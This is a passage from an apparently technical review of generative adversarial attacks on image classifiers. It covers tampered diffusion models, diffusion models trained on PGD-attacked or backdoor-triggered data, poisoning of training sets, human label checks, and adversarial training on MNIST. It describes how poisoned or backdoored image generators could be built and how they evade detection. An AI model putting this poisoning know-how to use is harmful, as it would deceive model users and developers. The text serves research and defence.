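| Cassette player | 0.42 | 0.26 | 76.3 | 47.1–57.5 |
| Golf ball | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105.3 | 38.4–60.7 |
| Garbage truck | 0.87 | 0.75 | 68.3 | 42.0–54.8 |
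| Church | 0.94 | 0.83 | 49.9 | 23.9–35.8 |
| Chain saw | 0.94 | 0.87 | 124.9 | 83.2–95.8 |
| Parachute | 0.69 | 0.63 | 54.2 | 29.1–39.5 |
| French horn | 1.00 | 0.98 | 70.2 | 45.1–53.3 |

The attack almost eliminated correct answers for tench and worked well for English springers, a breed of spaniel. For French horns, it changed the classifier's answer on two of 100 images. Average accuracy over the ten classes fell from 83% to 58%. Beerens and Higham suggest that some classes need larger changes to the weights, which might reduce image quality. The French horn result doesn't fit this explanation well, because the attack had already moved those pictures more than three times as far as those of any other attacked class, measured against the original model's pictures from the same starting noise.

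Most models had little effect on accuracy for the nine classes they weren't trained to attack. One exception was the chain saw model, which lowered accuracy on cassette players from 0.42 to 0.29. It reduced accuracy on cassette players almost as much as the model trained to attack them did, and more than it reduced accuracy on chain saws.

Beerens and Higham conclude that image quality remains high and that people could not tell the two models' images apart. They base this on their own visual comparison and did not test other people. In every class, FID is highest for the model that attacks that class, so fine-tuning did change those images measurably. It is harder to say how much of the change is visible, because FID uses the internal features of an Inception network and the attack was trained against Inception-v3. The attack may therefore disturb those features more than the picture. The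 absolute values mean little, since FID tends to be high when it compares only 100 images.

### Tampered models

Once someone has fine-tuned a model like CRAFTed-Diffusion, the attack needs only an unsuspecting user to download the model and run it normally. Beerens and Higham warn that this is a real risk because large diffusion models are so expensive to train that most people rely on models from others. In their example, someone could alter a model so that an automatic moderation system flags every picture of some category as inappropriate. They also suggest that a developer could prove ownership of a model by building in a few harmless misclassifications as a watermark, much as mapmakers add fictitious streets to catch copyists.

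Their experiments support part of this warning by showing that the weights can hide such an attack, at least for some classes. But they measured errors only on the classifier used in fine-tuning. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's classifier would have to rely on transfer, which they did not test. The loss also only lowers confidence in the correct class. Making a moderation system give a specific wrong answer would require a targeted loss, like the one Dunn and colleagues used, which was much harder to satisfy on ImageNet.

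A user who has the original developer's checksum can detect any change to the file. A checksum doesn't help with the many models that people openly share as fine-tuned versions, because their weights are supposed to differ from the original. For those, a user would have to generate images of many classes and compare a classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original model's images. That would easily expose the tench model, but not the French horn model.

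## Training a diffusion model on images that have already been attacked

The fine-tuned generators learn to fool a classifier because its errors are part of their training loss. In *Deceptive Diffusion* (preprint 2024, conference proceedings 2025), Beerens and colleagues instead attacked a standard image collection with PGD and trained an ordinary diffusion model on the attacked images, without changing its loss. The model generates new images that the classifier gets wrong, using the normal sampling procedure and no gradients from the classifier.

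### From attacked digits to new ones

The experiment ran as follows.

1. Train a classifier on MNIST. It was a convolutional network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits, and it labelled 99.02% of the test images correctly.
2. Attack all 60,000 training images with a version of PGD that limits the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation to 2, runs for up to 1,000 iterations and accepts any wrong class.
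3. Keep the 51,918 attacked images (86.5%) that the classifier now gets wrong, and give each one its original label.
4. Train a diffusion model from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Ask the model for digits in the usual way, starting from pure noise.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_2$ bound of 2 lets the attack change 100 of the 784 pixels by 0.2 each, or all of them by about 0.07. Beerens and colleagues set the high iteration limit to collect as many successful attacks as possible. At that limit, the attack could need 60 million classifier gradients in total, but these are computed only once, whereas AdvDiffuser needs them throughout the sampling of every new image.

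The diffusion model trained on attacked images generated 100 images of each digit. The classifier assigned a label other than the requested one to 93.6% of the 1,000 images, including all of the 9s. For a diffusion model trained on the original digits, the rate was only 0.5%, so almost all the mismatches come from the attacked training data. The 93.6% is higher than PGD's 86.5%, but this does not make the model a stronger attack, because its training set left out the 8,082 digits on which PGD had failed.

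Nobody labelled the generated digits, so the 93.6% includes any that do not show the requested class. The low rate for the clean model suggests that such a model rarely draws the wrong digit, though training on perturbed images could make its output less legible. Beerens and colleagues print 100 samples of each digit and find them convincing. Unlike Dunn and colleagues, they did not search the training set for near copies of the generated images. A model that had memorised its attacked training images would fool the classifier without learning anything general. Memorisation seems unlikely with about 5,000 images per digit, but a nearest-match search would have shown whether it occurred.

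### How a denoiser can learn the errors

The diffusion model learns about the classifier only through the training images. Each of these images lies on the wrong side of a decision boundary, the border between regions of image space to which the classifier assigns different labels. A diffusion model that reproduced the distribution of these images perfectly would generate only images that the classifier mislabels. It would not need to represent the boundary, as long as it copied the faint changes made by PGD along with the digits.

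It may seem surprising that a denoiser can learn such faint changes, since it trains on images that contain much more noise than perturbation. At the point where $a_t=0.5$, a perturbation $\delta$ of length 2 has a typical size of 0.05 per pixel, and the noise has a typical size of 0.71. No single pixel reveals the perturbation. But small changes add up over many pixels, just as they do in a classifier's score. Along the direction of $\delta$, the perturbation shifts the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-a_t}$. The ratio of the two is

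$$\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

which equals 2 in this example. A shift of two standard deviations is easy to notice for a network that has learned where to look, and using it would reduce the squared error on which the network trains.

This explanation is an inference from how diffusion models work, and Beerens and colleagues did not test it. It holds only if PGD's perturbations have regularities that a network can learn. They probably do, because they all target the same classifier and MNIST digits of one class look much alike. The new digits also tend to produce the same kinds of error as PGD, even though the diffusion model never received the wrong labels, which supports the explanation.

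### Faint patterns in other generators

Research on watermarks gives more direct evidence that generators copy patterns too faint for people to notice. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) embeds hidden fingerprints in training images and finds that they carry over to generators trained on those images. In *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023), Ditria and Drummond added one faint pattern to every aeroplane in CIFAR-10 and trained a diffusion model on the whole dataset with no extra loss term. A separate detector network found the pattern in the generated aeroplanes. When they marked only a fifth of the aeroplanes, the signal was much weaker but still statistically detectable.

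A fixed watermark is easier to learn than PGD's perturbations, which differ from image to image. Ditria and Drummond used the same mark for a whole class because they expected a diffusion model to have difficulty learning marks that depend on the image.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of pattern in *Data-Chain Backdoor*. An attacker plants a backdoor in a classifier through its training data, so that the classifier gives any image with a certain pattern, the trigger, the label the attacker chose. The researchers added triggers to CIFAR-10 images of one class, trained a diffusion model on the result, and then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table shows how often a trigger on a real test image produced the attacker's label. "Direct" refers to a classifier trained on the marked real images, without a diffusion model.

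| Trigger | Type of pattern | Whole class marked: direct | Whole class marked: via diffusion | Half marked: direct | Half marked: via diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | simple | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | simple | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | fine-grained | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | fine-grained, differs by image | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

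The diffusion model fully preserved the simple triggers when they were on every image of the class, but the fine-grained ones lost 23 to 36 percentage points. COMBAT is the closest to PGD's perturbations, and its 75.0% shows that a diffusion model can reproduce much, but not all, of an image-specific pattern.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on COMBAT images worked far worse, with a success rate of 2.5%. Lu and colleagues give three reasons. Stable Diffusion's compression of images blurs fine detail. Denoising tends to produce smooth results and remove faint patterns as if they were noise. And a model already trained on a huge number of ordinary images does not easily learn new fine detail. Redesigning the trigger to survive blurring and adding terms to the fine-tuning loss raised the rate to 46.5%.

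The MNIST experiment avoided most of these obstacles. Its images were small and greyscale, its diffusion model worked directly on pixels and was trained from scratch, and PGD had altered every training image. The same method could easily do much worse with a large pretrained model.

### A weaker result on colour photographs

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the MNIST result on another dataset. The closest attempt is *DiffAdv*, an undated student project by Cheng, Hu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They fine-tuned a diffusion model already trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 images that they had attacked with PGD. The attack targeted a ResNet-50 with 93.65% clean accuracy. Its $\ell_2$ bound was 5, which allows a typical change of 0.09 per colour value if values run from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.07 per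 pixel on MNIST.

They added some noise to real test images and used the model to remove it, instead of generating images from pure noise. The classifier's accuracy on the results was about 15% lower than on images processed by a model trained on clean data, a far smaller drop than on MNIST. They also trained models on images that PGD had pushed towards "cat". The classifier still labelled only about 10% of the processed images "cat", which is the share of cats in the test set.

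The model had almost no effect when it removed all the noise in one step, probably because a denoiser trained with squared error predicts an average of all the images that might lie behind the noise. Perturbations that differ between those images mostly cancel out. Over many steps, the sampler converges on one image, which can include a particular perturbation.

Several differences could explain why Cheng and colleagues got a weaker attack than Beerens and colleagues. The test images kept some of their original, correctly classified structure, the fine-tuning was short, and photographs vary more than digits. The project did not test these explanations separately. Beerens and Higham later moved to colour images, but they used an adversarial loss on Stable Diffusion instead of attacked training data.

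### Mixing clean and attacked images

An attacker may be able to alter only part of a training set. To test this case, Beerens and colleagues took the 51,918 digit images on which PGD had succeeded and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images in each class with their attacked versions. They trained one diffusion model on each of the six mixtures and generated 100 images per digit with each model.

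The simplest prediction is that a model trained on a mixture behaves like the fully attacked model for a matching share of its images and like the clean model for the rest. If $p$ is the attacked share, the classifier's accuracy on the generated images should then be

$$(1-p)\times 0.995+p\times 0.064$$

At $p=0.4$ this gives $0.6\times 0.995+0.4\times 0.064$, or about 0.62. The measured accuracy was 0.646.

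| Attacked share of training images | Accuracy predicted by mixing | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| 60% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 27.2% |

Beerens and colleagues call the decline roughly proportional, and explain it by assuming that every training image has equal weight. The mathematics of denoising makes this more precise. Let $w$ be the probability that a given noisy image $x_t$ came from an attacked training image. The best estimate of the finished picture $x_0$ is then

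$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacked}}[x_0\mid x_t]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[x_0\mid x_t]$$

At the start of sampling, the image is pure noise and $w$ equals $p$. As the noise disappears, $w$ moves towards 0 or 1, because the image increasingly resembles one kind of training image or the other. An ideal sampler therefore produces an image of the attacked kind in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and rarely produces one halfway between the two kinds.

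The measured accuracy is 2.2 to 2.6 points higher than predicted in all four rows. With 1,000 images per model, any one of these gaps could be chance, but four in the same direction suggest that the models reproduce the attack slightly less often than it appears in their training data. This fits the watermark and backdoor experiments, where patterns also carried over less well when only part of a class had them, though the drop on MNIST is much smaller.

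Visible triggers can behave in the opposite way. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) put a trigger on images from other classes, mislabelled them as garbage trucks, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the result. These images made up 10% of the training set, which has ten classes of similar size, so about half of the images labelled as garbage trucks had the trigger. When asked for a garbage truck, the model generated images with the trigger 73.4% of the time, and most of those did not show a garbage truck.

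They also found that stronger classifier-free guidance increased the share further. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish one label from the rest, and here the trigger appeared with only one label. In the MNIST experiment, PGD altered the same share of every class and the sampler used no guidance, which probably explains why the model did not amplify the attack. A developer who trained on images with only one attacked class and sampled with strong guidance might get a higher share of adversarial images than the mixing formula predicts.

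### Image quality as the classifier measures it

Beerens and colleagues assessed their images with the class-aware Fréchet distance, which computes the FID separately for each digit and averages the ten results. For each digit, a network converts the generated and real images into lists of features. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

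$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

MNIST images have a very low resolution, so the attacked MNIST classifier, without its last layer, replaced the usual Inception network. It produces 128 features per image.

The generated digits' distance from clean MNIST digits rose steadily with the share of attacked images in the training data. When all the training images had been attacked, the generated digits were about as far from the clean ones as digits that PGD had attacked directly. By this measure, the diffusion model imitates attacked data well.

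The FIDs here have the same problem as CRAFTed-Diffusion's, since the attack targets the features used to compute them. An attacked digit that anyone could read can still have features far from those of clean digits, and a smudge with the same features as an attacked digit would score just as well. The estimates are also rough, because 100 images per digit are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 128 features. Beerens and colleagues used equal sample sizes for all the comparisons, which should remove most of the resulting bias but not the random error.

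### Poisoned training data

The method in the mixing experiment could also be used to attack people who build image generators. An attacker could alter part of a developer's training data, which is called poisoning, without access to the model, its weights or its training code. The labels stay correct, so checking the images against them would not reveal the attack if the perturbations are hard to see. The developer would then train the model normally and unknowingly release a model that produces adversarial images.

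The damage is limited because it grows in proportion to the share of images attacked. The smallest share that Beerens and colleagues tested was 20%, which is a lot of data to alter unnoticed, and the classifier then got 16.8% of the generated images wrong. If the mixing formula holds for smaller shares, altering 1% of the images would raise the error rate only from 0.5% to about 1.4%. As with CRAFTed-Diffusion, an attacker who does not know the victim's classifier would have to rely on an attack made against another classifier transferring to it. Beerens and colleagues list images that fool several independent classifiers as future work.

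It is also uncertain whether a developer could detect the poisoning. Pan, Yao and colleagues found that existing detectors of poisoned data worked better on a poisoned model's output than on its training set. In one case with 5% poisoning, the AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.873 on the training set and 0.990 on the output. They attribute the improvement to the larger share of triggers in the output. PGD's perturbations have no common trigger and did not become more frequent on MNIST, so the same detectors may not help. Beerens and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a computable signature of their attack. A developer could compare a classifier's answers with the requested labels, but that would reveal the attack only if the images fool that classifier.

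The risk is greatest when people use generated images to train other models. Lu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from a diffusion model to a classifier this way even when every generated image has the right label. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) studies similar attacks, including one in which a request for one class returns images of another class with a small magenta patch. The attacker wants a classifier trained on these images to mislabel images with the patch and to work normally otherwise.

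Beerens and colleagues also propose using their generated images for defence, by adding them to a classifier's training data with the correct labels, but they did not test this. It could backfire, because earlier work they cite found that adversarial examples can effectively poison a classifier's training data. PGD computes its perturbations for one fixed classifier, and a new classifier could learn to treat them as clues to the label instead of ignoring them. Standard adversarial training reduces this danger by recomputing the attack as the classifier changes.

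## Checking that generated images still show their intended class

When a classifier disagrees with the intended label of a generated image, either network may be wrong. If the intended label is 3, the classifier may have misread a clear 3, or the generator may have drawn an 8 or an unreadable smudge. Nobody labelled deceptive diffusion's digits by hand, so the 93.6% error rate on them could include both kinds of mistake.

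Perturbation attacks mostly avoid this problem because they make small changes to an image with a known label, but larger changes can still alter its class. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people judge images from five tools that provoke errors by altering pixels, latent vectors or the outlines of digits. The tools keep the original label for each altered image, but that label was not always still correct.

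### Why misclassified images are the doubtful ones

A generator that rarely draws the wrong thing can still produce many false successes. Suppose that a share $g$ of its pictures fail to show the intended class, and that the classifier misreads a share $e$ of the others. If the classifier never gives the intended label to a picture that doesn't show it, the share of misclassified images that are truly adversarial is

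$$V=\frac{(1-g)\,e}{(1-g)\,e+g}$$

The certified MNIST classifier that both Song and Dunn attacked misclassifies 1.8% of ordinary test digits, so $e=1.8\%$. If only one generated image in 100 doesn't show its intended class, $V$ is 64%, close to the 66% that Dunn and colleagues measured for a GAN they had not tuned to attack.

Tuning raises $e$, which should raise $V$. If the classifier misread half of the good pictures and $g$ stayed at 1%, $V$ would be 98%. Dunn and colleagues measured 80%, so tuning probably also made the generator draw the wrong digit, or no digit, more often. They measured 90% against an ordinary classifier with no defence. Tuning against a more robust classifier therefore seems to make the generator produce more pictures that no longer show their intended class.

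Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that when a classifier disagrees with an image's intended class, the classifier is usually wrong. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For random linear functions, they prove a bound on the average change per output that shrinks as the number of outputs grows. A small change to the latent vector should therefore change the image less than it changes the classifier's scores. They acknowledge that the argument needs strong assumptions. A small average change in pixels can also change the class, as when closing the gaps in a 3 makes it an 8.

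### Asking people for the label

Five crowd workers voted on the class of each of Song and colleagues' images. They chose from one button per class, plus an "N/A" button for images that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. Without that button, workers would have to guess the class of an unrecognizable image, and some guesses would match the intended label. As a control, the researchers ran real MNIST digits through the same procedure, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. They avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST because their classes are more ambiguous.

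Success rates against the two certified classifiers vary widely between digits, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often the majority saw the intended digit in images that had fooled the classifier.

| Intended digit | Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier | Kolter and Wong's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
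| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |

Ones and sevens did worst against both classifiers. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to make a classifier misread it without turning it into something else. The settings may also have contributed, because Song and colleagues gave the auxiliary classifier's loss term a weight of zero in all their MNIST experiments. Nothing in the loss therefore prevented the search from changing the digit.

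A majority vote can also hide a lot of disagreement. All five workers agreed on only about half of the adversarial images, though this share varied somewhat between datasets.

Dunn and colleagues collected 100 judgements for each pair of intended and target labels, and did more to make sure that workers paid attention. They accepted only workers with good track records, set a minimum time per question and mixed in images with known labels. The instructions also told workers to give particular answers to certain questions, and about 10% of the work failed that check. Almost none failed on the images with known labels, which suggests that careless labelling was not a serious problem.

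Kollovieh and colleagues used more raters on fewer images. Sixty people labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each kind, with an "Other / I don't know" option. They saw the adversarial images before the clean ones, so they could not use the clean ones as hints. The majority label was correct for every real photograph. The 70% for adversarial images made from noise is based on only 50 images, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be between about 56% and 81%. Kollovieh and colleagues argue that human studies should become standard for unrestricted attacks, and note that none of the unrestricted attacks they used for comparison came with one.

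### Asking people whether the image looks real

An image can keep its class and still look fake. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog that is obviously an animal but highly unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues still count such an image as an adversarial example, while Song and colleagues require adversarial examples to look realistic too.

Realism matters in comparisons with PGD, because an attacker can always raise PGD's success rate by allowing larger changes. To roughly match their own attack's success rate against the two certified classifiers, Song and colleagues had to raise PGD's $\ell_\infty$ bound to 0.31 and 0.2. They showed workers an adversarial image beside a real one and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits therefore looked more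 natural than the heavily perturbed ones, but workers still spotted them well above the 50% rate expected from guessing.

Dunn and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the side-by-side test. Workers mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues' images made to fool the same classifier. In another test, workers had to find the one generated digit among ten, with a bonus for each correct answer. They missed it half the time, whereas they would have missed it 90% of the time by guessing at random. They missed digits from the untuned GAN 53% of the time, so most of the artificial look came from the original generator.

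Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that earlier human tests lacked the statistical basis for such claims. In their own study, 346 participants who had passed a colour-blindness test gave over 34,000 ratings of real and attacked ImageNet photographs. An attack counts as imperceptible if the average rating of how modified its images look is within 0.2 of the average for real images. The study tested three attacks that change colours and three based on diffusion models, and all six failed. The definition excludes images made from scratch, because it requires an original that the classifier labelled correctly.

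### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest in which people judge whether an attacker's image is unambiguous. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean images and must get the rest right. Attackers have full access to its code and weights and may submit any image. One confident mistake on an unambiguous image breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize pool.

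The difficulty is deciding what counts as unambiguous. At least three judges would look at each submitted image, and all had to agree that it definitely contained one of the two objects and definitely not the other. They could answer "definitely" only if they were confident that no other judge would disagree. The object had to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and paintings and toys did not count. Defenders could appeal to a review board.

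These rules are much stricter than a majority of five. They would reject some real adversarial examples, such as a bicycle half hidden by a tree, but the images they accept are almost certainly real ones. That suits a contest in which a single image decides the outcome, though an attack success rate computed this way would be too low.

The full contest seems never to have started. It was meant to follow a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that perturb pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. A copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato with 100% accuracy under all three. In April 2020 the organisers were checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a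 project listing updated in December 2025.

The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had themselves shown that a classifier could stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to its input and hiding its confidence scores, without becoming any more robust.

### Automatic substitutes

Human labels are slow to collect, so many papers report only automatic measures, and some frameworks for comparing attacks don't consider whether an image still shows its intended class. Alotaibi and Ahmed, for example, compare attacks only by success rate, transfer, number of queries, perplexity (a measure of how natural a text is) and ability to evade defences.

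The Fréchet distance (FID) compares whole sets of images, so it can miss images that show the wrong class. If a generator drew 8s when asked for 3s and 3s when asked for 8s, the set and its FID would be unchanged. Computing the distance separately for each class would expose the swap, but a small share of wrong images would still barely change the averages. In Kollovieh and colleagues' human study, people disagreed with many of the intended labels, although FID was still low at the guidance strength used.

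Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare an image with a reference, so they don't apply to an image generated from noise, which has no reference. For edited images, they measure how much the image changed rather than whether its class changed. For example, repainting a car might give a large distance even though the image still shows a car.

Riccio and Tonella tested another kind of automatic check, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from the classifier's training data, so it reconstructs familiar images well and strange ones badly. The check marks an image as invalid if the reconstruction error is large. Two checks of this kind accepted 84% of the tools' images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They did worse on complex photographs and on simple images that people could read easily but that looked unlike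 the training data. These checks also don't use the intended label, so a clear 8 passes even if the generator was asked for a 3.

A second classifier can check the label, but it may misclassify the same images as the target classifier, because adversarial examples often transfer. Song and colleagues took MNIST images that had fooled one adversarially trained network and whose labels people had confirmed, and gave them to five other classifiers. The five classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly, or between 63.0% and 84.9% when the attack had also added pixel noise. If one of these classifiers had been used to check the labels, the images it misclassified would have been wrongly counted as the generator's mistakes.

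Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are the newest substitute. In *SCOOTER*, GPT-4o consistently flagged images from four of the six attacks, while people noticed all six. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of image generators, asked a vision-language model whether an object in a generated picture was intact and what colour it was. The model agreed with a human annotator on 88% of pictures, but on one generator it found a smaller difference in how often objects were destroyed than the annotator did. Such a bias would matter here because the check has to catch destroyed objects.

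Neither study had a model label images made to fool a classifier, and agreement could well be lower on those. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that changing each colour value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale can change how a vision-language model describes an image. Those changes were designed to fool the vision-language model itself, so images made to fool an ordinary classifier may not have the same effect. The risk is greater if the model judging the images is also part of the generator's training loss.

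### Wrong labels in the training set

In adversarial training, every false success adds a wrong label to the training set. Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 generated images to the training data in each round, and do not describe checking their labels. If 80% of the images keep their intended class, the other 16,000 have the wrong label. After one round, they would make up 11% of the training set, which also includes the 60,000 real MNIST digits. The generated images accumulate, so after 30 rounds there would be 480,000 wrong labels, or nearly 20% of the total.

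The 80% figure is only a rough guide to this experiment because it comes from a different target classifier and a generator tuned with an attack rate of 0.1. Dunn and colleagues used a rate of 0.4 for adversarial training, which probably produces more images that don't show their intended class. But if the 80,000 images included some that the classifier had classified correctly, most of those would have the right label.

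The errors also depend heavily on the digit. If the generator produced 8,000 of each digit and the lower per-digit rates of Song and colleagues applied, about 4,100 of the "ones" would not show a 1, compared with about 260 of the "eights". Dunn and colleagues trained the classifier to almost 100% accuracy on the training data. With 11% of the labels wrong, it must have learned the wrong labels too.

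### What filtering costs

People could check every image. Participants in *SCOOTER* gave about 98 ratings each in an 18-minute session, or one every 11 seconds, and the suggested pay was £9 an hour. At that speed, five votes on each of 80,000 images would take about 1,200 hours and cost £11,000. Thirty rounds would cost £330,000, and each round would have to wait for the votes. The votes could also correct labels. If an image was meant to be a 3 but people see an 8, it can stay in the training set with the label 8, so only unreadable images would have to be removed. Requiring all five votes to agree would give cleaner labels but might discard half the images.

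A second classifier takes very little compute to run. In Song and colleagues' transfer test, one adversarially trained network would have kept 93.7% of the valid images. If the second classifier kept the same share and rejected 95% of the invalid images (a guess), about 60,000 valid and 800 invalid images would remain of the 80,000, and the share of wrong labels would fall from 20% to 1.3%. The filter would also remove about 4,000 valid images that fool both classifiers. Those are probably some of the most useful for training, because they expose a weakness that different networks share.

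Kollovieh and colleagues suggest rejection sampling for adversarial training. It uses weak guidance to protect image quality and keeps only the images that still fool the classifier. This doesn't check whether an image still shows its intended class, so the labels of the images behind their 70% figure would need a further check.

A cheaper precaution is to have people label a random sample. Five votes on each of 1,000 images would take about 15 hours, cost around £140, and estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 2.5 percentage points. The defender could use that estimate to decide whether cleaning the whole training set is worth the money.

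## Adversarial training on generated adversarial images

Adversarial training with PGD creates new attacks for every batch, so the training images always match the classifier's current weaknesses. A defender who trains on whole generated images has to decide how often to make new ones, and whether to retrain the generator as the classifier improves. Experiments on MNIST suggest that retraining matters a great deal, because a classifier soon learned to resist a generator with fixed weights but was still fooled by one that could be retrained.

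### Thirty rounds against a retuned generator

Dunn and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the classifier design from a public MNIST challenge by Mądry and colleagues. Each round had four steps:

1. Reset the GAN to the weights it had after ordinary pretraining.
2. Fine-tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, using the attack loss in about 40% of them.
3. Generate 80,000 images, aiming for any wrong answer, and add them to a pool that also holds the images from all earlier rounds.
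4. Train the classifier on the whole pool, making 30 passes, until it labels almost every image in the pool as intended.

Each time the GAN was fine-tuned in the first few rounds, the share of generated images that fooled the classifier rose to over 80%. The same thing still happened after 30 rounds, when the pool held 2.4 million generated images. By then the classifier had gone through hundreds of thousands of updates by the reported count, or about nine million if it really made 30 passes over the growing pool in every round. The generator started from the same point each time and needed only 5,000 updates to fool the classifier.

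Song and colleagues' latent search did much worse against adversarial training. Dunn and colleagues trained the same classifier design on images from the search, and 300 updates on batches of 64 images (19,200 in total) were enough for an effective defence.

The two experiments also differ in how often the training images were refreshed. In the latent-search experiment, the classifier received newly made images at every update, much as in PGD training. In the other, it trained for long stretches on images that the GAN had made to fool an earlier version of it. Dunn and colleagues did not try a generator that keeps training alongside the classifier, as the learned perturbation attackers do. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the outdated images rather than the retuned generator's greater freedom.

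### Why it helps to move last

The contest resembles a game in which the defender chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$ and the attacker chooses the generator's weights $\phi$. Let $S(\theta,\phi)$ be the share of generated images that fool the classifier. Then

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi S(\theta,\phi)\ \ge\ \max_\phi\min_\theta S(\theta,\phi)$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses after seeing the classifier, while on the right-hand side the defender chooses after seeing the generator. The attacker does at least as well by moving last, because extra information cannot hurt. The left-hand side describes a deployed classifier, because its weights stay fixed while attackers study it.

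Suppose a classifier has only two weaknesses. It misclassifies slanted 7s as 1s and thick-stroked 4s as 9s, each 90% of the time. Training on either kind of digit cuts the error rate for that kind to 5% and leaves the error rate for the other unchanged. In the first round, the generator learns to draw slanted 7s.

| Classifier has trained on | Errors on slanted 7s | Errors on thick 4s | Success of the first generator | Success of a retuned generator |
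|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| slanted 7s | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| slanted 7s and thick 4s | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After one round of training, new images from the first generator fool the classifier only 5% of the time, but a retuned generator produces thick 4s that fool it 90% of the time. If the defender then discarded the 7s and trained only on the 4s, the classifier might lose its resistance to slanted 7s, and later rounds could alternate between the two weaknesses. Dunn and colleagues guarded against this by keeping every image in the pool.

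The latent search also adapts to the current classifier, using its gradients for every image, but it can only find images that its generator already produces. If that generator draws slanted 7s and never thick 4s, one round of adversarial training is enough to stop the attack. The quick defence therefore shows that the classifier learned to handle one generator's output, but it is little evidence that the classifier can handle unrestricted adversarial examples that this generator cannot produce.

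In the example, the pool closes both gaps after two rounds, but in the real experiment the generator could still fool the classifier after 30. Dunn and colleagues argue that an unrestricted generator has so many ways to fool a classifier that it is unlikely to run out. That is plausible, but a classifier could also fail because it memorises each round's images without learning anything that carries over to similar ones. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks overfitted in much this way. Testing the final classifier on new images from the earlier rounds' generators would help to tell these explanations apart. If it still failed, memorisation would be the more likely cause, and if it succeeded, the generator must have found new ways to fool it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be able to resist the earlier attacks, but give no figures for such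 a test.

### No human check in the later rounds

A third possibility is that many of the later images no longer showed the intended digit. Dunn and colleagues do not report checking those labels, so the figure of over 80% includes every image that the classifier labelled as something other than the intended digit.

This could matter more as training goes on, because once the classifier has fewer real weaknesses, drawing a different digit becomes a relatively easy way to lower the attack loss. The settings also favoured fooling the classifier over realism. Each round used the attack loss for about 2,000 steps and the ordinary GAN loss alone for 3,000. The generators whose images people did label had about 4,500 and 40,500 GAN-only steps, so they had more chance to repair damaged digits. Wrong labels in the pool could make the problem worse by teaching the classifier mistakes that the next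 generator can exploit.

The conclusion that this form of adversarial training failed is probably right, though the exact success rate in the later rounds is unknown. The GAN goes back to its pretrained weights every round, so any loss of quality cannot build up over the 30 rounds. The success rate was also high enough that, even if only half of the images that fooled the classifier still showed the right digit, around 40% of all the generated images would be real adversarial examples, far too many for a classifier that had become robust.

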